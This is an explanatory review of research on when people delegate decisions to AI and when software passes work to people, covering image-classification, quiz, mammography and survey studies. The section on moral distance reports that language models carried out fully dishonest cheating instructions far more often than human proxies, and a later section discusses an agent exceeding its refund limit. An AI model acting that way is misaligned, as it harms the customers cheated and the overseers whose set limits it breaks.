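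For the 59 easier images, which at least 70% of people working alone had classified correctly, participants' average certainty closely followed how hard the image was. But for the 41 harder ones, they felt about as sure of an image that most of them got wrong as of one that most got right. They were applying a sensible rule to a bad estimate of *p*, and Fügener and colleagues conclude that they lacked metaknowledge.

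"Lacked" is a little strong. When people in the first group kept an image, they were right 43% of the time at certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. They clearly knew something about their own chances, though not enough to sort the hard images. The analysis of hard images also measures difficulty by how other people did, and a dog breeder may be right to feel sure about a photograph that everyone else finds hard.

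Reluctance to delegate, as distinct from difficulty choosing what to delegate, may also have played some part. People without advice delegated only 13% of the images, even though they knew the AI was fairly accurate and it was free to use. People in the automatic group reported higher certainty on easier images than difficulty alone would explain, and the researchers suggest that some inflated their ratings to stop the software from taking images away.

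Practice with feedback did not help. In 2021 the researchers showed 141 people the correct answer, the AI's answer and their own after each image, while 148 others saw none of this. The group with feedback delegated 12.4% of the images and the group without it 12.0%, and their accuracy was almost the same. An earlier working paper, *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (2019), also found no benefit from feedback. But participants in 2021 scored only about 54% on a task where similar groups had scored about 74%. Many may not have been paying attention, which makes the 2021 experiment a poor test of whether feedback can teach people their limits.

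### Delegating the decision or taking advice

The participants in these experiments never saw the AI's answer before deciding. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) compares letting the AI decide (automation) with letting a person decide after seeing the AI's answer (augmentation).

Their model distinguishes two ways people and AI can complement each other. Under *between-task complementarity*, the AI is better at some tasks and people at others, which favours automating the AI's best tasks. Under *within-task complementarity*, the two can do better on the same task by combining their judgements, which favours augmentation. When both exist and people's time is limited, the best arrangement in their image data was for the AI to handle relatively easy images alone, people to handle relatively difficult ones alone, and the two to work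 together where they were about equally good. Part of the benefit comes from people spending less time on easy work.

The choice between automation and augmentation also depends on how well people use advice. The paper's appendix shows that automation gives better results when

(AI's odds of being right) ÷ (person's odds of being right) > (how often she ignores wrong advice) ÷ (how often she ignores right advice)

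Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%. The odds of being right, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, are 4 for the AI and 2.33 for the person, a ratio of about 1.7. Augmentation, in which the person decides with the AI's advice, beats delegation if the share of wrong advice she ignores when she was initially right, divided by the share of right advice she ignores when she was initially wrong, exceeds that ratio. If she ignores 90% of the wrong advice and 40% of the right advice, the result is 2.25, and augmentation gives 83% correct decisions against the AI's 80%. If she ignores only 60% of the wrong advice, the result falls to 1.5 and augmentation gives slightly under 79%.

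On an easy task where the AI is right 95% of the time, the left side rises above 8, so her involvement helps only if she ignores wrong advice more than eight times as often as right advice. This is a good reason not to have a person review every easy case, even before counting her time. But the formula assumes that she is equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is, which is often untrue because the same blurred photograph can confuse both.

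### Information about both parties

If people delegate badly because they misjudge *p* and *q*, better information should help. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 240 people. Each participant judged whether 12 US residents earned more than $50,000 a year. For each resident, participants saw age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and chose whether to delegate the case to an AI.

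One group could also look up how incomes were distributed, for example within an occupation. A second could look up how accurate the AI was for people with a given attribute. A third could look up both, and a control group could look up neither.

Income information alone raised the accuracy of the person and AI together by 1.7 percentage points over the control group, and information about the AI alone raised it by 2.5, but either difference could be due to chance. Providing both kinds of information raised accuracy by 7.2 points, a statistically clear improvement. Although the AI was better than the participants and the group with only AI information delegated the most cases to it, that group gained little. This suggests that people with both kinds of information did better because they chose better cases to delegate, not because they delegated more.

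The result fits the delegation rule, since income data help a person judge her own chances and accuracy data help her judge the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues report that the benefit came partly from changes in how suitable people thought the AI was and how difficult they found each case. But they collected the difficulty ratings after people had decided whether to delegate, so those ratings are weak evidence of what people were thinking at the time. A company could still use the main finding cheaply. The kitchenware manager, for example, would probably learn more from seeing the agent's error rate on each type of claim beside her own than from a single overall figure.

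### A quiz tournament

Online workers sorting dog photographs have little at stake and no special skill. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents.

In one part of the game, a moderator reads out clues that start hard and get easier, and any player, human or AI, can interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earns ten points. A wrong interruption can lose the team five points and shuts it out of the question. A team delegates by leaving its AI active, and between rounds of questions it can mute the AI for the rest of the game. After a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the AI immediately.

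The researchers recorded 387 of these delegation decisions and estimated what would have happened if the teams had chosen differently. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active. They captured 79% of the gain available to a team with perfect foresight. But they muted an AI at the best moment only 9% of the time, and 73% of the decisions came too late. These are estimates, because nobody can know whether a human teammate would have answered a question that an AI had already spoiled.

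The players' success is consistent with the image experiments. To decide whether to mute the AI, players had to judge its general reliability, which they could do by watching it for an hour. Its recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they muted it. To choose which images to keep, people had to judge their own chances on each one, and being wrong feels the same as being right. People may therefore be better at deciding whether to delegate a kind of work than at choosing which individual cases to delegate.

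In the other part of the game, teams gave their own answer, saw answers from two AIs and then made a final choice. Their own answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for always picking the better of the two AIs. Teams also improved at choosing between AIs that disagreed, from 27% correct to 75% over the tournament. The advice was valuable, but it saved the players no work because they had to consider every question themselves.

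An AI's agreement could mislead a team. When one of the AIs repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

### Finding a fact and using it

The AIs in the quiz explained their answers, and Gor and colleagues compared which features of an explanation predicted a correct answer and which predicted players' choices. One of the best predictors of correctness was a language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question. Players' choices were more closely associated with surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations.

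A quotation proves only that a model found a passage. *Reading Is Not Using*, a preliminary draft from August 2026, measures how wide the gap between finding and using can be. The researchers took the annual reports of 12 US companies and wrote a risk disclosure for each, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They asked a language model whether to buy or sell the shares, with the disclosure in place and with neutral paragraphs in its place:

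influence = judgement with the disclosure − average judgement with five neutral replacements

They then surrounded the company's information with more and more unrelated text. In a document of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the disclosure raised the model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. At 32,000 tokens and above, it had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph. But when the researchers asked the model directly about the risk described in the document, it answered correctly for all 12 companies, even at 128,000 tokens.

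The same thing happened with disclosures that companies had written themselves. In 20 complete annual reports, removing the disclosure had essentially no effect on the judgement of the study's most capable openly available model, even though it could find the disclosure every time. More capable models generally kept using the information in longer documents, but they too responded to it less strongly.

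At full length, the main model still tended to rank severe risks above mild ones, but it reacted to the difference less than a fifth as strongly as before. A manager who tests an agent by changing one fact and resubmitting the case should therefore also check how much the decision changes.

The researchers raised the disclosure's influence to 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens by asking the model what the report said about the particular risk, then placing a short, structured answer immediately before the buy-or-sell question. Repeating the original paragraph there did little, and longer reasoning, which they tested on a commercial model, didn't restore the lost influence. When the model summarised the document in sections and decided from its notes, the disclosure had no influence, even in short documents, because the notes left the risk out.

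The successful method works only if somebody knows what to ask about. It may also overcorrect, since its 8.5-point effect is more than twice the effect the disclosure had in a short document. The study has no correct answer against which to judge either figure, so it measures whether information changes a decision but not whether it improves one.

### Long tasks and models' knowledge of their limits

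An image has one correct label, and a mistake on one image does not affect the next. But when an agent rebuilds a shop's returns website, the result can be good in some respects and poor in others, an early mistake can spoil later work, and the delegator can step in halfway. Delegating the website may also save weeks rather than the seconds saved on an image. The delegation rule still applies if the expected value of the result replaces the chance of being right, but that value is much harder to estimate before the work starts.

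Errors also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 67% of the time, if errors are independent and it never repairs one. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so the figure is too low, but it shows why success on short tasks is a poor predictor of success on long ones. Dividing the work lets each party take the parts it does best, but it can also lose information between them, as happened when the model decided from its own summaries.

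The exact gains from the image experiments are therefore unlikely to carry over. It should still be true that a pair can outperform its stronger member only if the two make different mistakes and somebody can tell in advance which of them is likely to be wrong. It is much less certain that the AI will be the better judge of this. GoogLeNet calculates a score for every class when it classifies an image. An agent that writes "I'm 90% sure" may have no comparable measurement behind the number, and on a long task it isn't always clear what the 90% refers to.

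In the quiz study, when the humans and an AI disagreed, relying on the AI's confidence to choose the right answer worked about as well as tossing a coin. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Each AI might have been well calibrated on its own, but a team that went with the more confident one would have chosen the wrong answer.

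Those agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, and the question-writers targeted AI weaknesses. The study therefore doesn't show how well the best models of late 2026 recognise their limits. Higher accuracy wouldn't prove that they do, because if a model is right 95% of the time but equally confident about every answer, users can't tell which 5% are wrong. Claude Code's frequent questions on complex tasks are a promising sign, but counting them doesn't show whether the agent asks when it would otherwise go wrong.

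A company can check this for its own agent. The kitchenware manager could record the agent's stated confidence on several hundred old claims and see how often the agent was right at each confidence level, separately for lost parcels and worn-out pans. If the agent was right no more often on claims it marked 90% than on claims it marked 60%, she should ignore its confidence and choose which types of claim it passes to her.

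## Why people hand decisions over or keep them

The kitchenware manager may decide a $40 claim herself even if she knows that delegating it would cost the shop less. She may enjoy settling claims, distrust software that once paid a fraudster, or feel that a customer deserves a person's attention. She may also have reasons to delegate that she wouldn't want to admit.

### Willingness, handover and satisfaction

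Studies of these reasons measure three things. *Stated willingness* is what people say they would delegate, usually after reading a description of a task. A *handover* is what they delegate when they could also do the work themselves. *Satisfaction* is how they judge the arrangement afterwards. The manager could say in a survey that she would never let software decide a refund, then hand over 160 claims a day once the queue grew, and be satisfied with the result.

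Much of the research relies on surveys and hypothetical scenarios. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) warns that people's answers may not match what they do during a live task.

Risk is a case where the two may differ. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) treats perceived risk as one of four factors that explain what people would delegate to AI. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people therefore hand over harmless operations and keep destructive ones. In the study, 73 undergraduates worked through 16 tasks in a system for managing a website, creating, reading, updating or deleting things such as posts and user accounts. One group had only the ordinary pages and buttons, another could also ask an AI assistant to do the work, and a third was told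 to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

Dizon and colleagues found no significant relationship between the type of operation and how much students used the assistant, even though a deletion is harder to undo than a search. But the students had little to lose, because the researchers had built the website for the experiment. A manager deciding whether an agent may delete real customer records could easily behave differently. The researchers measured reliance by counting messages to the assistant, so a task that took five messages because the assistant misunderstood would count as heavier reliance than one it completed after a single message.

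The assistant greatly reduced clicking, scrolling and moving between pages, but students who had it did not finish significantly faster. People may therefore delegate to save effort even when they save no time, and a company that measured only speed would miss this benefit.

Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much the students used the assistant. This fits the survey of coding agents by Wu and colleagues, where developers differed from each other far more than activities did. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* seems to conflict with these findings. In that study, 289 US adults rated how much of a task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

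These results are compatible because a study can only detect differences between the tasks it includes. Creating a post and deleting one are much more alike than booking a flight and comforting someone in distress.

### What predicts willingness

*To Delegate or Not to Delegate?* (Strunk, Banh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 26 articles and derives six factors that influence whether people delegate to agentic systems. It examines how these factors relate to the level of delegation and to attributes of the person, the system and the task, and calls for more research on how the factors depend on each other.

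Lubars and Tan's shorter list consists of motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. They define difficulty by comparing what the task requires with what the person can do, which is similar to Baird and Maruping's appraisal. Difficulty gives the manager a reason to delegate a claim, but difficult claims are often risky too, which gives her a reason to keep them. She can't tell from each factor's usual effect what to expect when two of them conflict.

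*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* estimated how the amount of automation people wanted differed with each of several factors, holding the others constant. Each participant judged one scenario from each of nine areas of life, out of 45 in total. The table shows the estimates.

| Factor | Difference in desired automation (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| One point more trust in the AI agent | +0.47 |
| One point more desire for the AI to take the lead | +0.20 |
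| Having already used AI for the task | +0.16 |
| One point more expected saving of money | +0.07 |
| One point more worry that life would become less fulfilling | −0.08 |
| One point more concern about privacy | No clear difference |

Trust has by far the strongest association with wanting an AI to do a task, but people who want this may report trusting the AI partly for that reason. Wanting the AI to lead explains little because it is so close to wanting it to do the work. If people distrust an agent because they fear for their data, holding trust constant removes part of the effect of privacy concerns. Participants worried about privacy most in mental health and personal finance, and they trusted the AI least in mental health.

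The result for fulfilment appears to conflict with research by Jin and Uchida, which *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* cites. They reported that people were more inclined to delegate difficult tasks when their motivation was high. This may be because "motivation" covers both wanting a result and enjoying the work. Someone who badly wants a holiday might let an agent book it, while someone who loves planning routes would plan their own.

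People can also willingly use AI to get their work done and still find that work less fulfilling. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites a study in which young professionals said ChatGPT reduced their sense of accomplishment when it removed the challenge from their work.

### Partial delegation

Researchers often treat delegation as a yes-or-no choice. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *From Whether to How Much*, instead let 272 participants choose how much they would delegate in 23 everyday scenarios. Partial delegation was the most common choice across the scenarios. She describes the study as exploratory.

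In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, participants wanted the AI to do none of the task in 16% of cases, all of it in 15%, and part of it in the other 69%. The scale partly explains the high share of partial answers, because three of its five options were partial and a person answering at random would pick one of them 60% of the time. Participants also disagreed more than the averages suggest. In personal finance, 19% of answers were "none" and 17% were "the entire amount", so an agent that did half of everybody's finances would suit many people badly.

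"Half the task" could mean that the refund agent decides half of the claims, or that it does all the work on every claim and leaves the manager to approve the payments. In the second arrangement, the manager keeps what Fama and Jensen call ratification. The study therefore treats execution, human involvement, leadership and authority separately.

Participants' answers suggest that execution and involvement, at least, are separate, so a person can want an agent to do nearly all of a task and still want to be involved. Once the researchers controlled for the other factors, people who thought a task needed more collaboration wanted neither more nor less automation.

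The evidence about authority is thinner because it comes from an open-ended question about how the AI should do the task. The researchers conclude that people often want *bounded autonomy*, in which the AI does much of the work but a person keeps the important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of usable answers explicitly asked for such review, approval or control, though others may have taken it for granted, since nobody asked them about it directly. The researchers also put the question only to people who wanted at least some automation.

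### The value of deciding for oneself

People may keep a decision simply because they like making it. This is hard to show, because someone who keeps a decision might also expect to decide better than the proxy would.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method to separate the desire to decide for oneself from the desire for money. They first found the terms on which a participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. On those terms, each option amounted to a gamble with known chances of known payments. The participant later priced each gamble with no decision attached. If she cared only about money, the two prices should be the same. If she instead priced the gamble from keeping the decision at $10 and the one from delegating it at $11.50, she had been willing to accept a gamble worth $1.50 less in order to decide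 for herself.

Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond what those rights helped them earn. Economists call this extra value the *intrinsic* value of a decision right, as opposed to its instrumental value.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) used experiments in France and Japan to test whether people might value decision rights for their own sake because they want independence from others, power, or self-reliance. In both countries, only self-reliance had a significant effect. Replacing a human proxy with software could satisfy someone who dislikes depending on other people, but someone who wants to rely on herself would have the same objection to both.

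On the earlier figures, delegating a $40 claim saves the shop $2.05, but this motive can outweigh the saving. If the manager would give up $3 to decide the claim herself, keeping it makes sense to her. The shop loses the $2.05, so its owner would rather she delegated. Companies may therefore delegate too little even when their managers know exactly how accurate the software is.

Participants in Fügener's image experiments delegated only 13% of the images when the choice was theirs. A taste for control might also help explain this, although poor metaknowledge accounts for much of their difficulty in choosing what to delegate. The experiments did not measure how much participants valued control, so they can't show how much it contributed.

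### Seeing an algorithm err

The algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described can persist even when the algorithm still outperforms people. The manager would show it if she took back all the small claims because of one payment to a fraudster, even though her staff made as many such payments.

By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. One likely reason for the difference is that Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's had mostly seen no record of how their algorithm performed.

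People's willingness to delegate also depends on the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites evidence that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective, and that they resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them. A manager might therefore accept an agent's decision about a lost parcel but not its judgement of whether a customer's disappointment was reasonable.

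Giving people a little control can reduce their aversion to algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict students' test scores using either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect statistical model. More people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and they predicted more accurately as a result. This was true even when they could make only very small adjustments.

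The shop could cheaply try the same thing by letting the manager change any refund by up to 5%, or $3 either way on a $60 refund. That would limit the harm from her worse judgements and might make her willing to delegate the claim. But it would give her less protection against the agent's mistakes, since she couldn't stop a false claim.

People don't necessarily expect to react strongly to an AI agent's mistakes. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract*, a commercial survey, asked consumers to imagine that an agent had booked a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Only 14% said they would stop using it, 55% would limit it to tasks that didn't involve money, and 31% would carry on as before and treat the mistake as their own. These answers are predictions about a hypothetical loss. The 31% is also hard to interpret because the survey didn't offer the option of continuing as before while blaming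 the agent.

### AI partners and human partners

People may hesitate to hand work to a colleague who may be busy, think the division unfair, or expect a favour in return. An AI agent raises none of these concerns, so people might delegate more to it than to an equally capable person.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) examined this in an experiment with 2,234 people, who spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank. Each worked with another participant or an AI agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two partners could chat, write text and choose or generate pictures in a shared workspace. The AI could do almost everything a human partner could, but it could not submit an advertisement.

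People with an AI partner made 62% fewer edits to the text than people with a human partner. The AI did 58% of the text work, compared with 50% for human partners. Ju and Aral describe this as 17% more delegation.

The 50% figure, however, would be the same no matter how much people delegated. The researchers measured delegation as the share of characters that the partner contributed, and in a pair of participants the two shares always average 50%. The 58% figure means that the AI wrote more than half of the text, but not necessarily that people asked it to. The software prompted the AI every ten seconds to consider acting, so it could fill in a headline before its partner had decided who should write it. The researchers identified the AI's text by looking for sudden additions of more than ten characters, which might also include text that a person pasted in.

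Some evidence supports a social explanation. People with AI partners sent proportionally more messages about the task and fewer social or emotional ones than people with human partners. Ju and Aral did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI until the work was finished, and those who recognised the AI left it somewhat more of the text than those who didn't. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign recognition, so people who handed over more may have noticed the AI more easily because it was writing so much.

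People who left more to the AI produced better text, according to independent raters, but not clearly better pictures. They also submitted fewer advertisements, which Ju and Aral suggest may be because the heaviest delegators were less engaged. Some people may delegate because they trust the AI, and others because they don't much care about the result.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, by contrast, participants trusted human workers more than AI agents, with average ratings of 3.41 and 3.02 out of 5. The two studies differ in many ways that could matter. This one asked for opinions about tasks that included health and emotional support, while the other recorded who wrote the text of an advertisement, a task language models do well and quickly.

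To test whether people prefer an AI *as such*, researchers have to compare it with a human proxy that performs equally well. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a proxy's would determine a third person's payment. Some could delegate to another participant and others to an algorithm programmed to match the performance of the people in the room. Each participant saw a chart of how well the available proxies had done. Any difference in delegation between the groups would then reflect whether the proxy was a person or an algorithm, rather than how good it was. Because the payment went to a third person, the choice was a moral one as well as a bet on accuracy.

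### Moral distance

Lubars and Tan mention that people may see delegation as a way to share blame. Delegation can also make it easier to do something wrong. A shop owner who would never tell an employee to refuse valid claims might tell an agent to keep refunds as low as possible, and not ask how it does so.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people could earn more by cheating. In one task, participants reported a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. They could delegate the reporting to a machine. Some did this by writing explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 3, report 3". Others chose example data for the machine to learn from, or set a general goal that favoured either accuracy or profit.

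People sought more cheating from an AI system when they could instruct it with example data or a general goal than when they had to write explicit rules. An explicit rule, such as "if the die shows 3, report 6", makes the lie obvious to the person writing it. With a goal such as "maximise profit", the person can get the same result without stating the lie.

An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that dishonesty increased whether participants chose to delegate or had to. If it had increased only among those who chose to delegate, dishonest people might simply have been more likely to delegate. The result for compulsory delegation suggests that vague instructions themselves encourage cheating. It is weaker evidence that people delegate *in order to* gain moral distance, since some participants had no choice.

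Köbis and colleagues also had people give instructions in ordinary language to human proxies and to large language models. People did not always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. Compliance differed more than the requests did, with the machines much more likely than the human proxies to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. A company that replaces its refund clerks with an agent may therefore unknowingly lose the safeguard of a clerk who refuses to cheat a customer.

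People pay to keep some decisions but gain from giving up others that they would rather not make themselves. Someone who sets a goal of maximum profit still controls the result she cares about but avoids making the specific choice to lie. Participants in Bartling's experiments had no such reason to avoid making their decisions.

### Delegation fidelity

Suppose an AI agent with a $100 refund limit pays a valid claim of $130. A customer-service manager might be angry even though the refund is correct, because the agent had no right to decide it.

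*Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes *Delegated Agency Theory* to explain such reactions. Its central concept is *delegation fidelity*, which is how closely a user thinks the agent's behaviour matched the terms she believes she set, including goals, constraints, permissions and remedies. The $130 payment has a good outcome but low fidelity. A $60 payment to a convincing fraudster has high fidelity despite its bad outcome, because the agent did what the manager had authorised.

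According to the theory, four features of the arrangement raise fidelity:

- *Contract specification quality* is how well the user sets the terms, for instance by saying whether the $100 limit includes postage.
- *Capability-context fit* is how well the agent's abilities suit the work.
- *Governance visibility* is how easily the user can see what the agent does and under which rules.
- *Recovery capacity* is how well the user can put things right after a mistake.

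These features reduce hidden information before the handover and hidden action after it. Higher fidelity should then improve how users judge the agent's usefulness, its ethics and how using it reflects on them. These judgements should affect whether users keep relying on the agent, complain or switch to another agent.

The theory explains why accuracy alone may not satisfy a delegator. It also includes a proposed index for measuring something more specific than trust. But it is still a set of untested hypotheses. The most useful test would compare users whose agents reach the same results, some by staying within their permissions and others by exceeding them. If both groups were equally willing to keep delegating, fidelity would add little to a theory based on outcomes.

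Because fidelity is a perception, it can also be wrong. If the manager forgets that she raised the limit to $140, a $130 refund will look like a breach. Her view of the agent's fidelity also won't change if it breaks a rule and she never finds out.

Vague terms are also a problem because an agent can hardly violate them. The owner who asked only for low refunds might feel that the agent had kept to the terms even after learning that it had refused valid claims. The customers, who never agreed to those terms, would have good reason to disagree.

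## When the software delegates to people

So far, people have mostly decided what to delegate to software, but software also delegates work to people. When the refund agent sends the kitchenware manager an $80 claim because the photographs are blurred, she becomes the proxy for a claim she had delegated to the agent.

### Four arrangements with one name

Writers describe at least four different arrangements as AI delegating to people. They differ in who set the goal and who can say no.

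| Arrangement | Example | Who set the goal | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on a case | The refund agent, which may decide small claims, sends the manager one that it can't settle | The shop | The manager can change the rule that sends her claims, but somebody has to decide this one |
| Assigning work | Scheduling software tells a warehouse worker to inspect 40 returned pans before lunch | The shop | The worker, at the risk of discipline |
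| Returning a task | An agent rebuilding the returns website stops because it lacks a password | The person who gave it the task | She can drop the task, but she can't make the agent finish it |
| Hiring | An agent pays a stranger to photograph a shop front | Whoever runs the agent | The stranger, before accepting the job |

In all four examples, a person or a company set the goal. The software chooses who does what, and sometimes how.

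An agent that returns a task is hardly delegating, because it gives up a right instead of passing one on. With the $80 claim, the agent does delegate, because it chooses which of the day's small claims to send away and keeps its right to decide the others.

A right to refuse also protects people less if they are penalized for using it. Tech Brew (2020) noted that software that manages workers may lower their ratings when they reject assignments. A driver who may decline any ride, but whose rating drops each time, isn't as free to refuse as the stranger with the camera.

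### Hidden information and hidden action

According to economists, most problems between a delegator and a proxy arise because one has information the other lacks and their goals differ.

The problems of hidden information before a handover and hidden action after it both follow from this. A shop that wants a clerk to read Portuguese complaints can't see how well an applicant knows the language, and the keenest applicants may be the ones nobody else would hire (*adverse selection*). Once hired, the clerk can approve complaints without reading them and go home early (*moral hazard*). If the clerk wanted exactly what the shop wanted, neither problem would matter much, because he would admit if his Portuguese was poor and would read every complaint even if nobody checked.

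Besides screening and monitoring, the shop can look for a signal, such as a diploma that a poor reader would struggle to get. It can also pay the clerk by results, or make him post a bond that he loses if he cheats.

Suppose the refund agent decides which of five clerks gets each Portuguese claim. It faces both problems and some of its own. To choose well, it needs data on each clerk's accuracy, which the shop may never have collected. It has to recognise when its own reading of a claim is unreliable, or it won't send the claim to anybody. It also can't offer a bonus or threaten dismissal unless someone has given it those powers.

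The delegator can also be the one with more information. In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, a nine-month study of Uber drivers, Rosenblat and Stark concluded that the imbalance of information was fundamental to the company's control over drivers. At the time, drivers had to accept a ride before they knew where the passenger was going. The usual remedies help a delegator learn about a proxy, so they would not have helped these drivers.

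### A fourth cause of trouble

Guggenberger and colleagues examined how well this theory works when software delegates. They selected 19 of 970 papers and interviewed 13 experts, including founders of healthcare start-ups, data scientists and academics who study work or markets. They grouped their findings under the theory's three classical causes of trouble and added a fourth.

The first is *information asymmetry*, which runs in both directions. People can't see why the software sent them a case, so they struggle to judge when to ignore its instructions. The software lacks facts that nobody has recorded, such as the manager's promise to a hotel chain. It may also have little information about the person. Guggenberger and colleagues point out that research on delegation rules has mainly focused on the software's confidence in its answer. Several experts thought the rules should also cover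 the person's strengths, and some added workload and availability.

*Conflicts of interest* can be moral, as when software pursuing a target proposes something the person thinks is wrong. They can also come from changes to people's routines and the fear of being replaced. Some experts warned that frightened workers might give the software false corrections to make it perform worse. Human managers seldom face this kind of hidden action, because their staff don't train them.

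The third cause is the *environment*, which includes the law, the damage a mistake could do, and whether people in that line of work expect a human to be in charge.

The added factor is people's *attitude to an artefact in charge*. People who distrust the software or feel superior to it may ignore its instructions even if they know it performs better than they do. The experts generally thought that seeing the software do well was more persuasive than reading an explanation of how it works, and two thought precise explanations could put people off.

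This attitude may not be a separate cause from conflict of interest. Employees resent human bosses too, and the fear of being replaced appears under both causes. To separate them, researchers would need to find people who refuse an instruction that is in their own interest *because* it came from software. They could give everyone the same instruction and tell half that a person had sent it. Interviews can't settle this, especially as Guggenberger and colleagues chose experts who had built or studied such systems, not people who had worked under one.

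Some of the experts' advice also seems unwise. They suggested that people sometimes need to feel in control even when they aren't, and that a company might choose not to tell staff that their instructions come from software. This could well increase compliance, but a worker who wrongly believes she has a veto will feel responsible for results she couldn't have changed, and one who doesn't know she is dealing with software can't watch for the mistakes software tends to make.

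### Choosing which mammograms a radiologist reads

Breast-cancer screening is a good setting for testing how software passes cases to people, because researchers can find out who had cancer. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig and colleagues tested Vara's software on past examinations from the German screening programme. The software scored each examination for signs of cancer. It classed those with the lowest scores as normal and those with the highest as suspicious, and referred the rest to a radiologist.

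On examinations from sites that had supplied no training data, a single radiologist caught 87.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.4% of the women without cancer. The software alone did worse on both counts, at 84.6% and 91.3%. With one choice of thresholds, the software decided 63% of the examinations and left the rest to the radiologist. Compared with the radiologist alone, this raised the share of cancers caught by 2.6 percentage points and the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared by 1.0 point.

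If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, this would catch one more cancer for about every 6,400 women and cause about ten fewer false alarms for every 1,000. The radiologist would also read 63% fewer mammograms, which may be the largest benefit.

As in the image experiments, the weaker party improved the result by choosing its cases well. The evidence also has the same limitation, because Leibig and colleagues combined the software's scores with decisions that radiologists had already made while reading an ordinary mix of mammograms. Radiologists who see only doubtful mammograms might concentrate harder or tire sooner. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends experiments that measure whether people detect planted errors, and a clinic could similarly add mammograms with known cancers to those referred to radiologists.

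Screening programmes have been more cautious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites where radiologists could use Vara's software. The software labelled more than half of the examinations normal, but radiologists still read them. When a radiologist cleared a woman whose mammogram had a very high score, the software prompted the radiologist to look again.

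With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. They chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments missed. The radiologists could refuse the software's requests, and did so for nearly three-quarters of about 4,000. The requests they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

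The study's results are impressive, but they are evidence for software that directs a radiologist's attention. The software did not make the final decision on any mammogram, so the study only indirectly supports the arrangement that Leibig and colleagues simulated.

A Swedish trial gave the software slightly more authority. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, randomly divided about 80,000 women into two groups. In the first, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the second, a program's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram, but the program couldn't clear a woman by itself. The second group had 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.1 in the first.

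### Working on what the software sends

These trials measured cancers and didn't examine what it is like to receive work from a program, and nobody in the Fügener experiments had received any. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues studied this experience in *Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2023 experiment with 196 people. Their model had learned to defer, passing on the cases that a person was more likely to get right.

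People who received cases this way performed better and were more satisfied than people who worked without AI delegation. Knowing that an AI had chosen their cases made no difference. The researchers attribute both improvements to *self-efficacy*, a person's confidence in her ability to do the task.

Part of this is unsurprising, because the model gave people cases that suited them, and people like getting things right. If a company's software instead sent staff every case it couldn't handle, including cases that nobody could, their confidence might well fall. The result is also evidence against attitude being a major cause of trouble, at least when the task is short and nobody's job depends on it.

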